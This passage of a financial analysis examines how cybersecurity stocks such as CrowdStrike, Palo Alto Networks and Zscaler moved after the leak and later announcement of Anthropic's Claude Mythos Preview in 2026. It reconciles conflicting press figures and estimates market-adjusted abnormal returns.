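In *CrowdStrike Slides 7% Today as AI Rivals Intensify Pressure*, Moadel wrote that the share was trading around $365 after opening at $392.62, but $392.62 was Thursday's closing price. The error makes it look as if CrowdStrike had fallen 7% since the market opened, when it had fallen less than 2%.

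The reported falls of 3% and 4% for Fortinet differ partly because of rounding. The share closed down 3.49%, which rounds to 3%, but rounding first to 3.5% can give 4%. The two premarket reports had already given 3% and 4%. Because Fortinet had risen 2.7% on Thursday, it ended Friday only 0.9% below Wednesday's close, compared with 4.2% for CrowdStrike and 4.0% for Palo Alto.

Tenable had the largest reported fall of any company in the table, and the largest gap between its low and its later price. A headline figure of 13% reflects only a brief low in early trading. Within about two hours of the opening, the stock had recovered more than a third of that loss. At 11:15 it was still down more than the larger companies. Netskope's loss, 6.3%, was the closest to Tenable's. Tenable's larger loss fits its business, vulnerability management, but Okta, an identity company, was down at least as much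 as CrowdStrike.

Reports also differ on CrowdStrike's loss since the start of the year. Moadel put it at 22% and Kumaresan at 21%, and both fit a starting price of about $469. StockStory's figure of 18.7% implies a starting price of about $453. That difference is too large for Friday afternoon's price moves to explain, so StockStory probably counted from a different day in early January.

### Which fund fell 4.5%

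VPNCentral, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Global X fund fell 4.5% to its lowest close since November 2023 and was down more than 21% for the year. Circlo, citing CNBC, reported that it was the iShares fund that fell 4.5%.

The 21% loss, and the November 2023 comparison reported with it, must belong to the Global X fund, because the iShares fund did not fall that far. The iShares fund began 2026 at $48.12, according to MarketBeat, so a 21% loss would have taken it to about $38. According to Stock Analysis' *iShares Cybersecurity & Tech ETF (IHAK)*, its lowest price in a twelve-month period that included the leak was $40.97, 15% below where it started the year.

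Circlo's figure for the iShares fund could still be right, since both the iShares and Global X funds hold security companies and might have lost 4.5% on the same day. Circlo described the loss as a decline "during the session", so it may also have been an intraday figure. It is still unclear whether the iShares fund closed 4.5% lower, so it is safer to use the number only for Global X.

The 2023 comparison can also mislead, because the Global X fund had already set such a low on 20 February. It set another on 27 March, below its February prices. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto closed that day 5.5% and 2.0% above their 23 February prices. Those two made up about 16% of the fund at the end of February, so its other holdings must have fallen on average over those five weeks. Zscaler was one of the weakest security shares. Higgins reported that it fell sharply again on the morning of Monday 30 March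 and was down around 40% for the year.

### The $14.5 billion figure

Some accounts say security companies lost $14.5 billion in market value that day. Particle.news' *Leak of Anthropic Draft on ‘Claude Mythos’ Hits Cybersecurity Stocks* and Techverse's *Leaked Anthropic Model* both give this figure without a source. The Techverse article attributes $5.5 billion of the loss to CrowdStrike, $7.5 billion to Palo Alto and the rest to Zscaler and others.

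The two large items are easy to check by multiplying each share's fall by the number of shares, which for Palo Alto was 816 million, according to Fund Library's *Palo Alto Networks Inc* (2026). From Thursday's close to Friday's:

CrowdStrike: $23.04 × 253.6 million ≈ $5.8 billion

Palo Alto: $9.34 × 816 million ≈ $7.6 billion

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto together lost about $13.5 billion, which leaves only $1 billion of the reported $14.5 billion for Zscaler, Fortinet, Cloudflare, Okta and every other listed security company. The $14.5 billion therefore looks like a total for two or three companies at around closing prices, and it is too low for the sector. Particle.news also pairs it with the Global X fund's 6.1% fall, which was measured at the morning low. At their lows, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto alone were down about $18.3 billion.

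Palo Alto closed above its pre-leak price on Tuesday 31 March, and CrowdStrike did so the next day.

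## How much of the fall on 27 March was due to the leak

The wider market's fall accounts for roughly half of the Global X fund's 4.5% loss on 27 March, and for 30% to 40% of CrowdStrike's 5.9%. The leak probably caused most of the rest of CrowdStrike's loss, because the shares fell almost entirely overnight, before the market had fallen far. But CrowdStrike's shares often moved by several percent that month, and the leak's effect is hard to see in prices over even a slightly longer period.

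### The market that day

The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for a month. President Trump had just given Iran ten more days to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, according to Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026). Brent crude oil rose 4.2% to $112.57 a barrel. Before the war, traders had expected two cuts in US interest rates in 2026, but they now expected none because expensive oil adds to inflation.

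The S&P 500 and the Dow each lost 1.7% on 27 March, and the Nasdaq composite, which has more technology companies, lost 2.1%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026) reported that this was the market's fifth losing week in a row. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 1.9% and ended more than 11% below its October peak, according to Bloomberg's *Nasdaq 100 Sinks Into Correction as Big Tech Keeps Falling* (2026).

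Interest rates strongly affect the price of a share like CrowdStrike's, because it depends mainly on distant profits, which are worth less today when rates rise. But rates hardly moved on Friday. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by 0.02 percentage points and the two-year yield fell by 0.06, according to Briefing.com's *Oil-driven selloff caps volatile week* (2026). Worry about rates may explain part of the slide in March, but it explains little of Friday's fall.

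### Subtracting the market's part

The calculations below subtract beta times the market's move and leave out the formula's constant, which is small. The Global X fund's loss of about 27% in the year to 27 February, reported by Stock Analysis, averages only about 0.1% a day.

If the fund usually moves exactly as much as the Nasdaq composite, its beta is 1 and the sum is:

−4.5 − (1 × −2.1) = −2.4%

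For CrowdStrike, MarketBeat's *CrowdStrike (NASDAQ:CRWD) Stock Price Down 4.9%* gives a beta of 1.06:

−5.87 − (1.06 × −2.1) ≈ −3.6%

The next table repeats both sums with other betas.

| Beta | Source of the beta | Global X fund | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | assumed | −2.8% | −4.2% |
| 0.85 | Stock Analysis, for the fund | −2.7% | −4.1% |
| 1.06 | MarketBeat, for CrowdStrike | −2.3% | −3.6% |
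| 1.16 | ChartExchange, for the fund | −2.1% | −3.4% |
| 1.5 | assumed | −1.4% | −2.7% |

The fund's abnormal return is twice as large with a beta of 0.8 as with a beta of 1.5. Published betas range only from 0.85 to 1.16, which puts the abnormal return between −2.7% and −2.1%. Stock Analysis gave a beta of 0.85. ChartExchange's *BUG Stock Summary* gave 1.16 over six months, 0.99 over one year, 1.04 over two years and 1.09 over three.

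The choice of index matters about as much. Published betas usually compare a share with the S&P 500, which fell less than the Nasdaq that day. Against the S&P 500, the fund's abnormal return is between −3.1% and −2.6%, and CrowdStrike's is −4.1%. CrowdStrike's abnormal return, measured in nearly the same way, was −8.7% on both 20 and 23 February, after the launch of a code-scanning tool. The leak therefore moved CrowdStrike's shares less than half as much as the launch did on either day, even though Anthropic called the leaked model far ahead of all others.

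Daily prices from around the time of the leak give only a rough estimate of CrowdStrike's beta. Comparing Stoculator's closing prices for CrowdStrike with the Nasdaq closes in FRED's *NASDAQ Composite (NASDAQCOM)* (2026) and StatMuse's *nasdaq open 2026* (2026) on 27 other days between 4 March and 15 May gives a beta of about 0.2. The standard error is almost 0.4, so the true value could easily be zero or 0.9. Most of those days also fall in CrowdStrike's spring recovery, when the share often rose whatever the market did. A proper estimate would use many months of prices from before the leak.

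### The overnight fall

Fortune published its articles late on Thursday evening, and CrowdStrike opened on Friday 5.5% below Thursday's close. The Nasdaq composite opened about 0.5% down, according to StatMuse's *nasdaq friday* (2026). Given CrowdStrike's beta of 1.06, its abnormal return at the opening was about −5.0%.

Most of the market's fall came after the opening. The Nasdaq lost another 1.6% by the close while CrowdStrike lost only 0.3%, which narrowed CrowdStrike's abnormal return to −3.6%. Buyers may have thought the first reaction excessive, or the investors who would have sold CrowdStrike in a falling market may have already done so that morning.

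An overnight fall of 5.5% was very unusual even for CrowdStrike. It was the largest move in either direction among the 59 overnight moves in Stoculator's prices between 23 February and 15 May. The next largest was a fall of 4.0% on 3 March. In the 24 sessions before the leak, the overnight moves had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1.4%, and Friday's fall was almost four times that.

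CrowdStrike had three other falls of more than 4% in March, and all three developed during the trading day:

| Date | At the opening | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March | +0.3% | −4.1% |
| 20 March | −1.1% | −4.5% |
| 24 March | −0.7% | −4.9% |
| 27 March | −5.5% | −5.9% |

Something investors learned between Thursday's close and Friday's opening therefore pushed CrowdStrike's share price down sharply. News about CrowdStrike alone would not explain why Palo Alto also opened 5.6% down. The Iran war can't easily explain it either, because bad news from the Gulf should have lowered the whole market at the opening. The leak is by far the best explanation. The same test would not work for the sell-off on 9 April, because it came two days after Anthropic's announcement, as CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* reported.

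### Other software shares

Software shares fell much more than the market on Friday. The software fund IGV lost 3.6%, according to Briefing.com. Datadog, which mainly sells software for monitoring companies' computer systems, lost 7.9%, more than CrowdStrike did. Reuters reported that the S&P 500's software index was at its lowest since April 2025.

The Global X fund fell 0.9 percentage points more than IGV, and CrowdStrike fell 2.3 points more. These differences could understate the effect of the leak, because the draft's claims about coding may have lowered other software shares too. If so, subtracting IGV's fall removes part of that effect.

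The losses among security companies fit the leak only partly. Tenable was down 8.3% by late morning, when the Nasdaq was down only a little over 1%. We would expect that if investors feared AI that finds security flaws, but we would not expect Okta's 6% loss. Fortinet and Cloudflare closed down 3.5% and 3.4%, about the same as software stocks in general, so there is little sign of a separate effect on them, but Palo Alto, Fortinet's longtime rival in firewalls, lost 6.0%.

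### Other reasons to sell CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's shares were already falling before the Mythos leak, losing 11% between 13 and 26 March. The 4.9% fall on 24 March was nearly as large as the one on 27 March, and MarketBeat attributed it mainly to investors moving out of highly valued software companies. A computer program wrote MarketBeat's alert, so the explanation deserves little weight by itself. However, *Hackers Using AI Give Cybersecurity Stocks a Shot at Momentum* (2026), published by Bloomberg on 7 April, similarly reported that security shares had sold off during the year along with the rest of the software sector.

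This selling could have added to Friday's loss, particularly as the market slid in the afternoon, but it does not explain why CrowdStrike opened 5.5% down after rising 1.8% on Thursday.

CrowdStrike's chief executive, president, finance chief and chief accounting officer had also sold shares on Monday 23 March. InsiderTrades' *CrowdStrike (NASDAQ:CRWD) CAO Anurag Saha Sells 1,138 Shares* reported that the finance chief, Burt Podbere, sold 15,918 shares for $6.53 million, which reduced his holding by 7.5%. InsiderTrades thought the executives' sales had worsened investors' mood.

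Insider sales are a poor explanation for Friday's fall. Podbere's sale was less than 0.5% of the CrowdStrike shares traded on Monday, and the price rose 1.1% that day. The sales were public by Thursday, when the price rose again. According to MarketBeat's count on 24 March, insiders had sold about $20.7 million of shares in three months, whereas CrowdStrike lost $5.8 billion of market value on Friday. A large sale by executives can worry investors out of proportion to its size, but there is no sign that this happened here.

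### What one day's prices cannot show

CrowdStrike's abnormal return over the full day was not exceptional. According to Options Analysis Suite, the share's annual volatility, calculated from the previous 20 days' prices, averaged 61.8% in March. This is equivalent to a typical daily move of 3.9% (61.8% divided by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year). The abnormal return of −3.6% or −4.1% was about one such move, and economists usually want about two before they call a result statistically significant.

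The Global X fund is less volatile. AlphaQuery's *Global X Cybersecurity ETF (BUG)* (2026) put its volatility at 28.3% a year in early March, or 1.8% a day. The fund's abnormal return against the Nasdaq was 1.2 to 1.5 times the daily figure. These comparisons are a little too strict, because volatility includes the market's movement and an abnormal return excludes it. Even so, the evidence for an effect of the leak is much stronger in the overnight move than in the closing prices.

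The result also depends on which days are used. The table uses CrowdStrike's closing prices from Stoculator, the Nasdaq's from FRED and a beta of 1.06.

| Period | CrowdStrike | Nasdaq composite | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's close to Friday's opening | −5.5% | −0.5% | −5.0% |
| Thursday's close to Friday's close | −5.9% | −2.1% | −3.6% |
| Wednesday's close to Friday's close | −4.2% | −4.5% | +0.5% |
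| Thursday's close to Monday's close | −3.2% | −2.9% | −0.2% |
| Thursday's close to Wednesday 1 April's close | +0.2% | +2.0% | −2.0% |

CrowdStrike had risen on Thursday while the Nasdaq lost 2.4%. Over Thursday and Friday combined, it fell slightly less than the index. If investors had been slow to sell CrowdStrike in a bad week, they might have sold it on Friday even without the leak. Delayed selling is unlikely to be the full explanation, given the size of the overnight fall, but it could account for part of Friday's loss.

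CrowdStrike's abnormal loss had almost disappeared by Monday's close. Two days later it was back to 2.0%, because the market had recovered faster than CrowdStrike. Such swings are normal for this share, so nobody can tell from these prices whether investors changed their minds about the leak over the weekend or something else lifted CrowdStrike on Monday.

Subtraction also works only if the war and the leak had separate effects that add up to the day's loss, but investors who are already nervous may sell more on the same news. Had the leak come in a calm week, CrowdStrike might have lost 2% or nothing. The prices of 27 March do not show what would have happened then, or why people sold. Some investors may have expected Anthropic to take customers from CrowdStrike, while others may only have expected other investors to sell.

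### Studies of other AI releases

Averaging over many events can avoid these problems, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did this for US shares, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. They built a weekly measure of growth in AI use from the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users. For each company, they estimated how closely its share price followed that measure over 13 weeks, after allowing for movements in the overall market. Each week they sorted companies by this "AI beta" into five groups of about 680.

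The group with the highest AI betas beat the group with the lowest by 1.7% over the five days around model releases from five leading developers, including Anthropic. Adjusted for the market and other known patterns in share returns, such as the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, the gap was 0.9%. The adjusted gap was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear by chance up to one time in ten if releases had no effect. Releases from other developers had a weaker effect.

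The adjustment removed almost half of the gap, even in an average over many releases, which is a reason to distrust unadjusted figures for a single day. The result can't provide a normal range for CrowdStrike's loss, however, because the study measures the gap between two groups, and a group of 680 companies is far less volatile than one share. Borri and colleagues also studied official releases, which they dated from developers' own documents and announcements, so they did not test how investors react to a leaked draft about a model that few people can use.

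*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of the leak, comparing market reactions to two Chinese models. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 with very low reported costs, and Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 at prices nearer to those of leading American models. Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, measured price changes over a few days around each market reaction but did not adjust them for overall market movements.

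| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |

The indexes fell by almost the same amount both times, but the worst losses were at different companies, in each case those that the news threatened most directly. After DeepSeek, investors sold Nvidia, which makes AI chips, apparently because cheaper models might need fewer of them. After Kimi K3, the heaviest losses were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of competing models.

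Taboga still does not claim that the releases caused the losses. Companies were publishing quarterly results in both periods, and in July the Iran war flared up again while investors were also selling chip companies. Taboga points out that the other news could have offset part of a release's effect as well as added to the fall, so the effect could be larger than the total fall. Likewise, if unrelated good news supported CrowdStrike's share price on 27 March, the leak could have lowered it by more than 5.9%.

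The reaction was clearer in the Nvidia case, where the stock lost 17.0% while the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0%. For the market alone to explain that loss, Nvidia would have needed a beta of 5.7. On 27 March, CrowdStrike would have needed a beta of 2.7 against the Nasdaq composite, and the Global X fund 2.1. Those are well above the published betas, but a couple of percentage points of ordinary daily movement would account for much of the difference.

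## April 2026: Anthropic announces the model and the shares fall again

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had both regained their pre-leak prices by Wednesday 1 April, but most of CrowdStrike's recovery came from the wider market. Its shares rose 6.4% from their close on 27 March, while the Nasdaq composite rose about 4.2%. At a beta of 1.06, the market's gain would account for roughly 70% of CrowdStrike's rise.

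By Monday 6 April, the day before Anthropic announced the model, CrowdStrike was at $398.61, 1.5% above its pre-leak price, according to Stoculator. Stock Alarm's *PANW* lists Palo Alto at $161.95, 3.6% above its pre-leak price.

### Two days of gains

CrowdStrike rose 6.2% on Tuesday 7 April and Palo Alto rose 4.9%. Fortune reported the announcement in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) at 2 p.m. New York time, two hours before the market closed. Both shares closed near their highs for the day, which would fit a rise after the announcement, though daily prices cannot show what time the shares rose.

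On Wednesday CrowdStrike opened another 4.0% higher and reached as high as $449.90, but it gave up most of the gain and closed at $426.51, up 0.8%. Palo Alto rose as much as 5.5% and closed up 2.3%. Hopes for a ceasefire between the United States and Iran lifted the whole market that day, according to Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026).

The ceasefire cannot be the whole explanation, because many other software shares fell that week. Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026) reported that an index of software-as-a-service companies lost 4.8% on Thursday 9 April, bringing its loss for the week to 9%. That implies a fall of about 4.4% from Monday to Wednesday, while CrowdStrike gained 6.9% and Palo Alto 6.5%.

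Zscaler did not share in these gains. It closed at about $138 on 8 April, compared with about $141 at the end of March, a price implied by percentages in Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Zscaler Stock Rattles Cybersecurity Sector on Guidance Whiff* (2026). CrowdStrike rose 9% over the same five sessions. One difference was that Anthropic had named CrowdStrike and Palo Alto as partners, but not Zscaler.

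### What Anthropic disclosed on 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) supplied the test scores and examples of flaws that the leaked draft had lacked. Anthropic said AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance.

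Anthropic called these flaws zero-days, meaning that the software's makers had not known about them, not that attackers were already using them.

The announcement described three finds, all of them patched by then:

- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls, had contained a flaw for 27 years. An attacker could crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
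- FFmpeg, which many programs use to read and write video, had a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the mistake.
- In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

The Linux example matters most for judging the threat from attackers. A single flaw often isn't enough for an intruder, and combining several into a working attack used to take rare skill. Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks".

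For many flaws that were still unpatched, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the document by April. Until then, outsiders could not verify most of the "thousands" of flaws for themselves.

Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, which asks models to reproduce known flaws in real programs, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. The new model thus failed about half as often. It also scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing bugs in software projects. DataNorth adds that it turned 72.4% of identified vulnerabilities into working attacks, something earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. That percentage must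 come from a particular test, so it can't be assumed to hold for software in general.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests after the announcement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast. The information available to investors trading on 9 April came mostly from Anthropic itself.

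### Why Anthropic held the model back, and who received it

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wanted to release models of this strength eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on an upcoming Claude Opus model that would pose less risk. It also expected other developers, possibly including less careful ones, to build models with similar abilities before long, and it wanted defenders to use the time before then.

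Anthropic named eleven launch partners for its programme, Project Glasswing. Two were specialist security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The others were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not name them. Some news reports put the total at about 40, which leaves out the launch partners.

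The partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic expected the work to include testing finished programs without seeing their source code, simulating break-ins and securing endpoints. CrowdStrike sells endpoint protection, so the model could help its engineers or eventually do some of the work customers pay CrowdStrike to do.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that they would pay $25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million to open-source groups through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, for a total of $4 million. It promised a public report within 90 days, by early July, and partners were to share what they learned as far as they could.

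None of these terms gave CrowdStrike or Palo Alto a share of Anthropic's revenue or exclusive use of the model. Microsoft and Cisco, which also sell security products, had the same access. On 6 October Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a broader programme with three levels of access. Any qualifying security team could apply.

### Thursday 9 April

Before US trading opened on 9 April, the portfolio manager Carlos Salas told fellow investment professionals in *CyberSecurity* (Salas, 2026) that the March sell-off had been "sharp but brief". He said sentiment had since reversed because AI-driven attacks would push companies and governments to spend more on security. CrowdStrike shares had their biggest one-day fall since February that day.

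The changes in closing prices for 9 April in the table come from CRN. The third column subtracts the 3.9% loss that Bloomberg reported for IGV, the software stock fund.

| Company | Named Glasswing partner | 9 April | Difference from IGV, in points | 10 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zscaler | no | −11.4% | −7.5 | no worse than −3.4% |
| Cloudflare | no | −8.6% | −4.7 | perhaps −3% to −5% |
| CrowdStrike | yes | −7.5% | −3.6 | −4.0% |
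| SentinelOne | no | −5.4% | −1.5 | – |
| Palo Alto Networks | yes | −3.9% | 0.0 | −6.7% |

The limit for Zscaler on 10 April is deduced from its lowest close in the year to November, which the data site Equibles lists as $118.05. The shares therefore closed no more than 3.4% below their 9 April close, though they fell to a three-year low of $114.62 during the day, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research. The range for Cloudflare assumes that the two-day loss of 11% to 13% reported in SentiSense's *Cloudflare (NET) Falls Following Anthropic Launch and Analyst Buy Call* covers 9 and 10 April.

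This time the losses grew during the day, whereas on 27 March the big security shares had partly recovered from their morning lows. When Reuters reported during the session, Zscaler was down 8.8%, and Cloudflare, Okta, CrowdStrike and SentinelOne were down between 4.9% and 6.5%. Zscaler, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike closed well below those levels.

CRN's list leaves out Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7. They sell vulnerability management, the business that the research firm Forrester expected the model to "break", so the list doesn't show how investors treated the companies most directly exposed.

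### A cleaner test than 27 March, in one respect

The main US share indexes rose on 9 April, CRN reported. On 27 March, the falling market had accounted for 30% to 40% of CrowdStrike's loss. A share with a beta of about 1 should have gained a little on 9 April, so CrowdStrike's abnormal return was somewhat worse than its actual loss of 7.5%. It was about twice the size of the March figure of −3.6% to −4.1%. Unless the market rose by more than 1%, it was a little smaller than the −8.7% on each of the two February days.

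Subtracting the market's return doesn't remove the effect of the fall in other software stocks. Snowflake, which sells data storage and analysis, lost 11.8%, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, lost 7.9%. Both have growing security businesses but are mainly known for other products. IGV closed at its lowest level since November 2023. Palo Alto fell by exactly as much as IGV, so its loss is no evidence of a fear specific to security companies. CrowdStrike fell 3.6 percentage points more than the fund, compared with 2.3 points more on 27 March.

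The announcement could also have caused part of the wider software loss. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist at JonesTrading, told Reuters that flaws this old showed how weak existing software was, and that AI was still advancing quickly against established software companies. An investor who agreed might sell both Snowflake and CrowdStrike, so the comparison with IGV may again understate the announcement's effect.

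Timing is a bigger problem. Investors had known about the announcement for almost two days, and CrowdStrike opened on 9 April only 0.1% below Wednesday's close. There was no overnight drop comparable to the one that tied the March loss to the leak. Reuters explained the delay by saying that the ceasefire had kept worries about AI "on the sidelines" on Wednesday, and that they returned as the truce began to look fragile. This is plausible, but a fragile truce should also have hurt the main indexes, which rose.

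The choice of starting date changes the result completely. The table uses closing prices from Stoculator and Stock Alarm.

| Period | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 April | +7.0% | +7.3% |
| 8 to 9 April | −7.5% | −3.9% |
| 6 to 9 April | −1.0% | +3.1% |
| 8 to 10 April | −11.1% | −10.4% |
| 6 to 10 April | −4.9% | −3.8% |

Between the day before the announcement and Thursday's close, CrowdStrike's shares fell only 1% and Palo Alto's rose. Thursday's selling may have been a delayed reaction to Mythos Preview, profit-taking after two unusually good days, or a response to something that happened after Tuesday.

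### Other news that week

On Wednesday 8 April, Anthropic also launched Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service for running AI agents, which SentiSense describes as a direct competitor to Cloudflare's platform for AI programs. SentiSense links this launch to Cloudflare's fall and to two-day losses of 18% at Fastly and 13% at Akamai. All three companies deliver web content through networks of data centres. SentiSense is an automated news summary and gets some basic facts wrong (it speaks of "the launch of Anthropic"), but its explanation makes sense because Fastly and Akamai have much more in common with Cloudflare than with CrowdStrike. Akamai had also made up about 8% of the Global X fund at the end of February, so a 13% loss there would have lowered the fund by about one percentage point for reasons that had little to do with finding software flaws.

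Investing.com's *Software stocks selloff* (2026) also attributes the software losses to a new AI model from Meta and to comments on competitive threats by Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against shares. Another cause, according to Reuters, was worry about private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Such funds had lent heavily to technology companies, and some of their investors were asking for their money back.

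Zscaler also faced a downgrade on the morning of 9 April, when Gray Powell, an analyst at the brokerage BTIG, cut his recommendation from "buy" to "neutral". Barchart's *This Analyst Just Cut Zscaler Stock to 'Neutral.' Here's Why* (2026) reported that his industry contacts described current demand as stable but were subdued about the next six to twelve months. The finance site Parameter reported that BTIG had spoken to five such contacts, who pointed to growing competition from Cloudflare and Netskope. BTIG now expected Zscaler's ARR to reach $4.355 billion in the company's 2027 financial year, about 2% below the average analyst forecast.

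A downgrade based on five conversations and a forecast 2% below average seems a small reason for Zscaler's shares to fall 11.4%. If investors had sold because they expected Zscaler to lose customers to Cloudflare, Cloudflare's shares should have risen. The downgrade probably added to Zscaler's fall that day, but these prices don't show by how much.

Zscaler's shares traded at 31.4 times expected earnings for the next twelve months on 9 April, down from 55.4 times at the start of January, Reuters reported. That 43% drop was close to the fall in the share price, so analysts' profit forecasts had hardly changed. This is consistent with investors doubting the company's profits beyond the next twelve months.

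### The warning to the banks and the fall on Friday

On Tuesday 7 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large US banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon, whose bank JPMorgan was a Glasswing partner, could not attend.

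*Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) reported that most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings. But the officials had called the meeting at short notice. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the government saw a risk to the whole financial system. None of Anthropic's published examples involved a bank's own systems. The closest was an attack on a web browser that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

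The meeting was private, and Bloomberg first reported it on Thursday 9 April, so the meeting cannot explain the gains on Tuesday and Wednesday. Neither Reuters' market report nor CRN's account of the closing prices gives it as a reason for Thursday's losses. If the news came out after the close, investors had all night to consider it, yet CrowdStrike and Palo Alto both opened 0.4% higher on Friday. There is no sign of a separate price reaction to the report. It is also unclear which way the shares should have moved, since a bank that takes such a warning seriously may well buy more security products.

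Both shares then fell during Friday's session. CrowdStrike fell as much as 7.7% and closed down 4.0%. Palo Alto, which had held up best on Thursday, fell as much as 9.4% and closed down 6.7%, a bigger loss than on 27 March. Investors traded 8.9 million CrowdStrike shares, about 50% more than on the day after the leak.

XTB's *"SaaS-pocalypse" continued* (2026) attributed the day's software losses almost entirely to news and speculation about what Anthropic's products could do. More official concern became public on Friday. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks about the same risks. These reports and the losses in other software shares may both have added to the selling.

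### Partners and non-partners

CRN wrote that the 9 April sell-off might surprise people because so many leading companies were working with Anthropic. Two of those partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, did somewhat better that day, losing 5.7% on average, compared with 8.5% for Zscaler, Cloudflare and SentinelOne.

Five companies are too few to conclude much from this gap. Two of the ten possible pairs did at least as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto, so a pair picked at random would do so one time in five. Even if the partners had had the two smallest losses, the probability of that happening by chance would be 10%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

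The companies also differed in other ways. Zscaler had been downgraded, and without it the gap shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.3. Cloudflare had to contend with Anthropic's new agent service. The fairest single comparison is between CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, because both sell endpoint security, and CrowdStrike, the partner, lost more (7.5% against 5.4%). The three companies not named as partners may also have had access to the model, since Anthropic had not named the 40 or so additional organisations that did.

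The partners' advantage mostly disappeared on Friday. Over the two days, CrowdStrike lost 11.1% and Palo Alto 10.4%, about the same as the 11% to 13% reported for Cloudflare.

The better evidence that partnership mattered comes from before the sell-off, when CrowdStrike and Palo Alto each gained about 7% over the two days when investors learned they were partners. But this comparison has even less data, because Zscaler is the only non-partner and its price for the eve of the announcement is missing. The two partners' shares may also have risen because investors expected large companies with many products to cope with AI better than smaller ones, whether or not Anthropic had chosen them.

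### To the end of April

CrowdStrike rose 6.1% on Monday 13 April, more than making up for Friday's loss. It closed above its 8 April price on 20 April, and Palo Alto did so a day later. Counting from the first day of losses, CrowdStrike took seven sessions to recover and Palo Alto took eight, compared with three and two after the leak. Neither share closed below its 27 March level during this period.

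The prices kept swinging. On 23 April CrowdStrike lost 4.6% and Palo Alto 4.4%, more than Palo Alto had lost on 9 April. Even so, both finished the month well up:

| | 26 March, before the leak | 8 April | 10 April | 30 April | Change since 26 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $392.62 | $426.51 | $379.02 | $445.75 | +13.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks | $156.36 | $173.78 | $155.73 | $179.32 | +14.7% |

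Zscaler recovered less. It may have briefly regained its 8 April price of about $138, since it closed at about $140 in thin trading on the London exchange on 21 and 22 April, according to Twelve Data. By 29 April it was at $134.73 in New York, according to AlphaQuery's *Zscaler, Inc. (ZS)*.

The Global X fund also lagged behind the two partners. It closed at $25.64 on 2 April, according to the data site YCharts, and Trendlyne's *Global X Funds* lists it at $27.05 on 1 May, a gain of 5.5%. CrowdStrike gained 14% over the same period and Palo Alto 11%. Based on their weights at the end of February, the two stocks contributed about 2 percentage points of the fund's gain, so its other holdings rose by only about 4% on average.

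## Why investors thought AI would hurt security vendors, and the replies

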